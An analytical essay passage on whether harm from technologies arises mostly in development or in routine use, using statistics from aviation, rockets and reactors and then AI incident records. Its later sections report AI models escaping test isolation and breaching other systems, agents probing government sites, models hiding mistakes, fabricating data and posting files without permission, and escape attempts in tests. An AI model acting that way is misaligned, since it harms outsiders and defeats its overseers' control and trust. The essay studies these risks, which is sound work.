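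The main statistical objection to such studies is that they treat accidents as independent. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents* (2012), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that this assumption is false. One accident can prompt operators around the world to change their reactors, and reactors that share a design or a site also share its weaknesses. Rose and Sweeting partly allow for this by counting the three Fukushima core melts as one accident. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque instead use a model that gives more weight to recent years, and find that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold.

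Their objection is sound, but the tenfold jump should not be taken literally, because the tsunami did not make the world's other reactors more dangerous. If one accident raises a model's risk estimate that much, a period without accidents will also lower it too quickly.

Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts up to the end of 2011, adding Chapelcross to the other three, which gave a rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years. Commercial reactors have run for more than 5,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another melt. At the earlier rate, the chance of no melts over that period would have been about 24%, so the record is only weak evidence of improvement.

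Engineers now calculate much lower risks. The World Nuclear Association puts the chance of core damage at about 1 in a million per year for the best plants in operation. Today's reactors would take more than 2,000 years to accumulate a million reactor-years, so the record of meltdowns cannot confirm the figure. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses near misses to estimate how often core damage will occur. Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so a change in the risk should show up sooner if operators report them.

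## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Development accounts for 0.02% to 100% of deaths from nuclear reactors, depending on whether Chernobyl counts as a test accident and whether projected cancers are included. Several other cases also have wide ranges. The table shows each main estimate with the lowest and highest figures that a defensible counting rule can produce.

| Case | Development share of deaths | Low and high | Share of major losses | Hazard ratio | Classification that moves the share of deaths most |
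|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | 7 of 24 (29%) | 2 of 19 (11%) and 21 of 24 (88%) | 5 of 8 fatal accidents (63%) | About 3 (Shuttle only, modelled) | Whether the Shuttle was still experimental |
| Rockets | 122 of 185 (66%) | 30 of 93 (32%) and 424 of 487 (87%) | 21 of about 250 failures (8%) | About 4 | Whether a military missile test counts |
| X-15 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) and 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 aircraft (100%) | None | Whether research was its routine use |
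| XB-70 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 1 and 2 of 2 (both 100%) | 1 of 1 aircraft (100%) | None | Whether a publicity flight counts |
| Osprey | 30 of 65 (46%) | No range | 4 of 16 aircraft (25%) | 27 for deaths, 10 for aircraft | None: acceptance in 2005 or 2007 gives the same share |
| Five airliners | 16 of 845 (2%) | 14 of 845 (1.7%) and 27 of 845 (3%) | 2 of 10 fatal accidents (20%) | Not known | Whether a delivery flight counts as development |
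| Home-built aircraft, 2011 | 9 of 67 (13%) | 9 of 67 (13%) and 15 of 67 (22%) | 34 of 224 accidents (15%) | About 3 | Whether first flights after a sale count as development |
| Nuclear reactors | 7 of 37 (19%) | 7 of 40,037 (0.02%) and 37 of 37 (100%) | 5 of 12 core accidents (42%) | Not known | Whether Chernobyl was a test accident |

The main estimates run from 2% to 100%, so there is no typical share. The loss figures are not strictly comparable because they count different events, including failures to reach orbit and non-fatal accidents in home-built aircraft. The X-15 pilot's death appears in two rows because it also counts as a spaceflight death.

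The rocket failure figures come from launch records that Benjamin and colleagues compiled for 1957 to 1999. Fifteen launcher families made at least five flights in that time, and the table counts each family's first five as development. Of these 75 launches, 21 failed (28%), compared with about 6% of later launches.

### Exposure grows faster than danger falls

Four cases have enough data to compare development with routine use, and in all four the danger per flight or per hour was higher during development. Most of the accidents still happened in routine use.

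| Case | Fall in accidents per flight or hour | Growth in flights or hours | Development's share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey, aircraft lost | 10-fold | 31-fold | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Home-built aircraft, first 40 hours | 3.3-fold | 15-fold | 288 of 1,622 (18%) |
| Rockets, first five launches | 4.4-fold | 48-fold | 21 of about 250 (8%) |
| Shuttle, four test flights (modelled) | 2.7-fold | 33-fold | 0.50 of 6.5 (8%) |

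Development would account for half the accidents only if the danger fell by the same factor as exposure grew. In these cases, the factor by which exposure grew was 3 to 12 times the factor by which the danger fell.

Older engineering data suggest a rough limit on how far failure rates fall as a technology matures. Benjamin and colleagues cite records in which new hydro-mechanical devices failed at up to 12 times their mature rate, and US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles at up to six times. Exposure has no comparable limit. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours in testing and the fleet then flies 30 million hours, exposure grows 10,000-fold.

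Deaths also depend on how many people each accident kills:

deaths in development / deaths in use = (ratio of accident rates) × (ratio of exposures) × (ratio of deaths per accident)

For the Osprey, this is 10.3 × 1/31 × 2.57, or about 0.86, which matches 30 deaths divided by 35. Test crews are small, so the last factor usually makes development's share of deaths smaller than its share of accidents. Among the five airliners, fatal accidents killed an average of 8 people in development and 104 in service. The Osprey is an exception because of the Arizona crash.

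The same formula explains the other cases with a high development share. The Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights, and the X-15 and XB-70 never entered service, so exposure in routine use was tiny or zero. The R-16 missile exploded with about 250 people nearby, so this one development accident killed more people than any of the rocket accidents in routine use.

A new design can also start out safer because its designers have learned from an older one's failures. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the early risk of the Soyuz and Molniya rockets was about ten times what engineers could have calculated from known dangers. The factor was about three for Atlas and about one for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, but those failures are part of Thor's record,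 so Delta's development looks safer than the work behind it was.

### The rule of three

Testing finds common faults quickly, but a rare fault can survive a long test programme. Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

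(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, but only for more than 30 trials. The Shuttle had only four test flights, so the first equation has to be solved exactly, which gives an upper bound of 53%.

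To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, testers need about 3/p trials, where p is the probability of the fault in each trial. Burst tyres punctured Concorde's fuel tanks about once in 15,000 flights, so its makers would have needed about 45,000 test flights for a 95% chance of seeing a puncture.

Drug trials have the same limitation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance applies the 3/n rule to side effects that doctors report only once a drug is on the market. Because 3/n is an upper bound, not a best estimate, it can make a side effect look more common than it is. This overestimate grows when analysts combine several such bounds, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

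The bound can also be too optimistic, because it holds only if the trials resemble service. Ten thousand test flights spread over a hundred new Comets would have put only a hundred flights on each aircraft, far too few for the metal to crack.

A well-chosen test can reveal much more than the rule suggests, as a single simulator session could have for the 737 MAX, but someone has to think of it. Benjamin and colleagues point out that testing subsystems separately tends to miss accidents like the Shuttle's, in which a failure in one part damages another. Testing the whole vehicle under flight conditions could expose such failures, but doing so often enough to establish a low risk usually costs too much.

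### Self-driving cars and flight software

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, apply this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to cover

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

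Measuring the death rate to within 20% is much harder because it takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on injuries.

By 2015 Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, their death rate could still have been up to about 210 times that of human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) accepts that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

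Google's project became Waymo, whose robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. The robotaxi service produced much better evidence than any test programme could have.

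The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody died. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of road, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Software that controls aircraft has to meet a far stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

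Removing bugs also takes too long to reach the target reliability. Each bug is rarer than the one before, so progress slows as the program becomes reliable enough to be useful. Butler and Finelli projected the rate of improvement from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

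Running several separately written programs and taking the majority result does not avoid the problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes, so the true rate might be once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure at either rate. When researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

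Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and can process each one quickly. Testers can skip the idle time between inputs and cover a long working life in a short test. A program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it would take only about 16 days to test to this standard. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

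### How airliners became reliable without such tests

Airliners seem to be an exception, because regulators require some of their critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, and the service record is consistent with that. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that engineers know how reliable these systems are from service, not from tests.

Officially, regulators test components and then calculate the reliability of the whole system. If two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. But that assumption is often doubtful. For example, engineers test an engine by firing dead birds into it while it runs, but birds fly in flocks and can hit both of a plane's engines at once.

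Downer thinks the calculations are accurate because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. A new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, so regulators can predict its reliability from theirs. Investigators study each failure in service, and the lessons still apply to the next design because it is so similar. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. As with Thor and Delta, engineers therefore learned about airliners partly from deaths that appear in the records of other aircraft.

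Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* makes the same argument in terms of a "march of nines". Going from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability means anticipating events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, and each further nine requires engineers to foresee something ten times as obscure.

Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens when designers abandon familiar designs. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights by Downer's count, though other counts are closer to 100,000. Downer concludes that it was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. That may well be right, but one crash is weak evidence. An aircraft with a true rate of one fatal crash per million flights would still have about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. Concorde's clean record before 2000 was also weak evidence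 that it was safe, because by the rule of three it ruled out only a fatal crash rate above about 1 in 17,000 flights.

The 737 MAX is harder to fit into the argument, because a change to a long-proven design led to both of its crashes. Downer answers that regulators cannot perfectly define what counts as a light modification, so the system relies on the manufacturer's judgement. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can always say after a crash that the change was bigger than it looked.

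Downer does not think reactors can follow the same path. There are too few of them, and their designs vary too much, for their operating record to confirm the reliability engineers predict.

### Removing the largest accident

Few of the shares stay roughly the same when the deadliest accident is excluded, so most of them depend too heavily on one event to describe the technology.

| Case | Accident removed | Share with it | Share without it |
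|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | Challenger or Columbia | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Rockets | R-16 | 122 of 185 (66%) | 30 of 93 (32%) |
| X-15 | Its only fatal crash | 1 of 1 (100%) | Undefined |
| XB-70 | Its only fatal crash | 2 of 2 (100%) | Undefined |
| Osprey | Arizona, 2000 | 30 of 65 (46%) | 11 of 46 (24%) |
| Five airliners | Air India 787 | 16 of 845 (2%) | 16 of 585 (3%) |
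| Home-built aircraft | A crash in routine use, assumed to have killed four | 9 of 67 (13%) | 9 of 63 (14%) |
| Nuclear reactors | Chernobyl | 7 of 37 (19%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The home-built share hardly changes because it is based on 54 fatal accidents, and the aircraft are too small for any one accident to dominate the total. The airliners' combined share is also steady because it averages over five types, but it describes none of them well, since four had no development deaths and the fifth had only development deaths.

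Development accounts for 66% of rocket deaths and 19% of reactor deaths when every accident is included. Leaving out the R-16 accident and Chernobyl reverses the order, to 32% for rockets and 100% for reactors. The difference between rockets and reactors is therefore mostly due to these two accidents.

### Pooling and averaging

Combining the cases does not solve the problem of small numbers. As with individual aircraft, the pooled share and the average are far apart.

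| Method | Development share |
|---|---|
| All deaths pooled, with only early deaths from radiation | 193 of 1,225 (16%) |
| The same, with 4,000 projected deaths from Chernobyl | 193 of 5,197 (4%) |
| The same, with Chernobyl counted as a development accident | 4,195 of 5,197 (81%) |
| Average of the eight shares | 47% |
| Average without the X-15 and the XB-70 | 29% |

The pooled figures count the X-15 pilot once. In the first row, the five airliners account for 845 of the 1,225 deaths, so the result mostly reflects airliners. Once the projected cancers are included, Chernobyl accounts for more than three-quarters of the deaths, and changing only how it is classified moves the result from 4% to 81%. The pool also combines one year of home-built accidents with several decades of data on everything else. Adding more years of home-built accidents would give them more weight, even if the technology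 stayed the same.

Averaging gives the XB-70 the same weight as the whole of civil nuclear power. The average also depends on how one divides the list into cases. Treating the X-15 and the XB-70 as a single case of "aircraft that never served" would lower the average from 47% to 39%. Splitting the airliners into five cases would also lower it, because four of them have a share of zero.

### A list of famous accidents

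Most of these technologies are on the list because their accidents are famous, so they are not a random sample. This affects the shares of deaths in development and routine use in ways that are hard to correct.

Suppose engineers develop 100 technologies. Five have a disaster in development, 15 have one in routine use, and 80 have none. Someone who lists only the technologies with famous disasters will find 20, and a quarter of those disasters will have happened in development. But the next technology's chance of a disaster in development is 5%, not 25%. Even a perfectly measured development share shows only how disasters divide between development and routine use, not how likely they are.

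It isn't clear whether fame raises or lowers the apparent share of deaths in development. A crash with hundreds of passengers becomes famous more easily than one with two test pilots, which favours routine use. But the X-15 and the XB-70 are famous as test aircraft, while few people remember uneventful programmes like the XP-59A's, which favours development. Secrecy also kept some accidents, such as the two Plesetsk explosions, off lists of famous accidents for years.

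This bias affects the data on home-built aircraft least, because the 2011 count includes every accident, however obscure. But most home-builts are new copies of proven kits, so their record is weak evidence about the risks of the first machine of a new kind.

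## When harm from AI has occurred so far

Within AI, testing and routine use are easiest to tell apart in automated driving. During tests, an employee of the developer usually sits behind the wheel. In routine use, the owner sits behind the wheel of a car with driver assistance, while a robotaxi has no one in the driver's seat.

### Automated driving

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during tests, and the operator was looking at her phone.

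Herzberg's death counts as a development death, although she had no part in the test. Most test flights mainly endanger the crew, but a test on public roads endangers anyone nearby.

Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by then. One death in that distance is about 30 times the death rate RAND used for American drivers in its mileage calculation. But because this estimate is based on a single death, its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below the human rate to about 170 times that rate.

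Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. By the time the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

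Those 13 Tesla crashes happened to customers, so they belong to routine use. With Uber's crash included, development accounts for 1 of 14 fatal crashes (7%). But Tesla labelled its automatic steering "beta", a software term for a version still under test. Counting beta use as development would raise the share to 14 of 14. The Shuttle had the opposite problem, because NASA called it operational when it had barely been tested. Tesla's customers had bought the cars and were driving them to work, which is better evidence of acceptance than the label.

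The 14 crashes also mix two technologies, because Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver. The best evidence on such cars in service comes from Waymo. The company calculates that over their 271 million driverless miles, its robotaxis had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes instead of about 58.

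Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report, so its own count may be slightly low. But it makes no allowance for serious crashes that human drivers fail to report. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a nearly twentyfold difference.

These figures don't give a death rate, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. They also count crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The figures also don't show what share of deaths occurred during development, since they exclude miles driven with a person at the wheel, which is how most road testing begins.

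NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, whether the cars are being tested or carrying passengers. The rule doesn't guarantee honest reports. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, and the robotaxi dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA and later admitted in a criminal case that the report was false. The omission was hard to hide because the crash happened on a city street and police investigated it, whereas there may be no outside witness when a language model misbehaves on its developer's own computers.

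### AI incidents before and after deployment

For AI systems in general, the largest public collection of incidents sorted by timing is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports that experts and members of the public submit to the AI Incident Database. It places only 2% of incidents before deployment and almost all the rest after it. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its overview, *How is AI harming us?*, so 2% would be about 32. In the tracker's timeline, the share before deployment is at most a few percent in any year.

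The AI Incident Database lists three possible values for timing: pre-deployment, post-deployment and other. Although this coding rule is simple, a share this small is sensitive to mistakes. If the language model wrongly labelled one in 50 post-deployment incidents as pre-deployment, those errors alone would produce a share of 2%. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the tracker's developers compared its classifications of ten incidents with the consensus of human experts. A random sample of ten would have an 82% chance of including no pre-deployment incidents, so a pilot of that size provides little evidence of how well the model recognises them.

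Most of these incidents are also little like a plane crash. People caused about half of them on purpose, and the most common type of system involved makes fake videos. Scammers can seldom use a tool before its developer releases it, so deliberate misuse almost always happens during routine use. Excluding deliberate misuse, as Boeing excludes sabotage from its accident figures, would raise the development share to at most about 4% (32 of 800).

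The tracker takes its timing categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described by researchers. The first version, in 2024, placed about 10% of those risks before deployment and 65% after it. These are percentages of risks discussed in papers, and even a widely discussed risk may never have harmed anyone. The 10% is higher than the tracker's 2%, but that could be because failures before deployment are rare or because few of them become public.

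### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

There is no reliable count of deaths caused by chatbots. The best-known cases are allegations that courts have yet to decide.

In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four concern people who died. The claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please.

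Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a state investigation of OpenAI in June 2026, and the company said it was cooperating. Florida sued that month, and eight more states sued on 14 October, according to the news site Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

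If the courts accept these claims, the deaths will count as deaths from routine use, because the people who died were using a released product. Deaths are classified by when they happened rather than when the mistake that caused them was made, so this would be true even if OpenAI had learned of the fault during testing, as the California plaintiffs allege.

Chatbots have so many users that it is hard to estimate their effect on suicide from total deaths. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the world average rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 90,000 of them would die this way each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have talked to one beforehand. Chatbots might also have prevented some suicides, which would not appear in lawsuits. The evidence in each case, such as the conversations, is therefore more informative than a count of users who died.

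### Failures before release

The most serious publicly known failure before release happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced for the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the models reached a limited amount of private data.

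This was a development incident under the definition used here, because OpenAI was still evaluating the models. Fifteen states that demanded answers from the company describe it differently. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania attorney general's office says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model that month. Taken literally, that would make the breach a case of routine use. OpenAI's description of an internal test is more specific and fits better with news reports that the test involved an unreleased model.

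OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. In that statement, OpenAI also acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

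In another interruption the next month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public first heard a different account. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

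Neither failure is known to have injured or killed anyone, but both show that an AI model can affect outsiders before its release.

Internal use (a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it) is harder to classify as development or routine use. OpenAI deployed one model to its staff for long-running tasks, then withdrew it after incidents and rebuilt its safeguards. The company also turned the failures into new tests, because its earlier tests had not captured what the model would do over a long series of actions.

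Those incidents count as development if development lasts until public release. But OpenAI now reviews a model before its staff may use it and again before public release. If passing the first review counts as acceptance, later failures in ordinary staff work count as routine use. That is closer to the rule for aircraft, since an air force's aircraft can enter service without ever carrying the public. But staff often use a model partly to find its faults, which is more like a test flight.

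### Why the public record leans towards use

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In some, models hid mistakes or made up data. In others, they put files on public websites without permission, or exchanged messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. An outsider counting pre-release failures in August would have missed all six. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common standard for disclosing such incidents and that the company was disclosing them voluntarily.

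Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, will take longer. The company still decides which category a case falls into.

Many more incidents may not yet be public. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something that evaluators would consider a problem. Some happened in internal tests and others in the real world, but Mills's unnamed sources did not say how many of each. Most are not known to have caused any harm.

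The totals are large partly because companies run so many tests. Mills reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by escaping its test environment, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Testers were trying to provoke many of these cases, which makes those cases more like the reactors that engineers in Idaho deliberately destroyed than like accidents.

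Even so, a small fraction of them would be enough to change the tracker's result. The table starts with the tracker's estimate of 32 pre-deployment incidents and adds hypothetical ones.

| Pre-deployment incidents added | Development share |
|---|---|
| None | 32 of 1,600 (2%) |
| 100 | 132 of 1,700 (8%) |
| 1,000 | 1,032 of 2,600 (40%) |
| 10,000 | 10,032 of 11,600 (86%) |

The higher figures would not be a fair estimate either, because they add minor misbehaviour from developers' logs but leave out similar misbehaviour in public use, most of which nobody reports. A consistent count would need the same threshold of harm in both phases.

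The way researchers gather incidents makes the imbalance worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its list from news articles, so it omits any failure that no journalist hears about (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own records, but its organisers acknowledge that after eight years this has not happened as they intended. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and the organisations using their systems rarely reported them.

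Better monitoring can also make development look more dangerous than before. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training and testing run in which models used tools. It has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models, so it will probably find more incidents even if the models behave no worse. The Osprey's list of known risks may have grown for a similar reason.

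Reporting bias probably doesn't fully explain the 2%. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that people use these systems in many different settings and that some of their abilities may be discovered only after deployment. Many more people also use a released model than test it, so, as with airliners, harm has far more opportunities to occur in use. The record is better evidence for the direction of the imbalance than for its size.

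### What developers must report about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the public can use them.

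The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model, theft of a model or tampering with one counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so whether it qualifies probably depends on the deception provision.

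The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. Researchers may therefore learn roughly how many incidents occurred without being able to classify each one.

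In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to meet the Californian and European rules, allows for risk assessments during development as well as after deployment.

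The EU's duty to report incidents is less clear for models that stay inside the company. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that a model used only for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that never released a model might therefore have to report a serious incident to California but not to the EU.

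## Whether the historical shares can forecast AI failures

Development accounted for 2% of the deaths from five airliners and 13% of the deaths from home-built aircraft in 2011. In both cases people did far more flying after testing than during it. People already use AI on a huge scale, so one could expect most of the harm from AI to come in routine use too. One could also expect the harm to start small, with a few bad accidents leading to better designs and stricter rules, as they did in aviation, long before anything catastrophic happened.

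This is a decent argument. It assumes only that AI resembles the technologies that large numbers of people ended up using, not that AI is safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI's benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They don't infer this from past death counts, and they reject that kind of calculation. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there are many similar accidents to count, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk.

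"AI as Normal Technology" uses history to show how slowly technologies are adopted: "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years." Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but the difference between how many people use a technology and how much they use it still matters for any estimate of exposure.

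Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of faults that testing missed. A tool from the health-software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to have them.

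"AI as Normal Technology" gives developers and deployers "the primary responsibility" for reducing accidents. It argues that market forces will do much to make AI safer, with regulation needed where they fall short. Its best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. The journalist Derek Thompson sums up the paper's view of history as an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

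The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection applies even more to the argument from death counts, which assumes that those technologies' numbers, as well as their general pattern, carry over to AI.

### Harm without customers

METR accepts that testing just before release makes sense when a product mainly endangers its buyers, as with cars and toys. But it argues that a powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, even before release. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. A model pursuing such goals might sabotage further research or copy itself to computers outside the company.

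*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) adds an economic reason to worry about this period. Skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. The most advanced systems might then exist only in-house. If development lasts until public release, any deaths these systems caused would give them a development share of 100%, like the X-15.

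Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers of an AI system capable enough to kill everyone can't learn from failure the way engineers usually do. If the system has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to try again, so they have to succeed on the "first critical try". That try comes when a system first has such abilities, whether or not it has any customers.

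In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the first critical try must succeed, but argued that researchers can learn from experiments and smaller failures before it. If capabilities grow in modest steps, each model gives some warning about the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations try out a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. For example, an organisation would not give a more responsible job to a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

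Developers can also stop, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. These replies are persuasive if the steps are small, the model behaves in tests as it will later, and people act on what they find. The last condition failed with the Shuttle, which NASA kept flying after finding problems with its seals and foam.

The steps may also be larger than people expect. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after the statement was published, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician guided the early work, so the proof doesn't strictly refute the forecast, but it makes the forecast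 look too slow.

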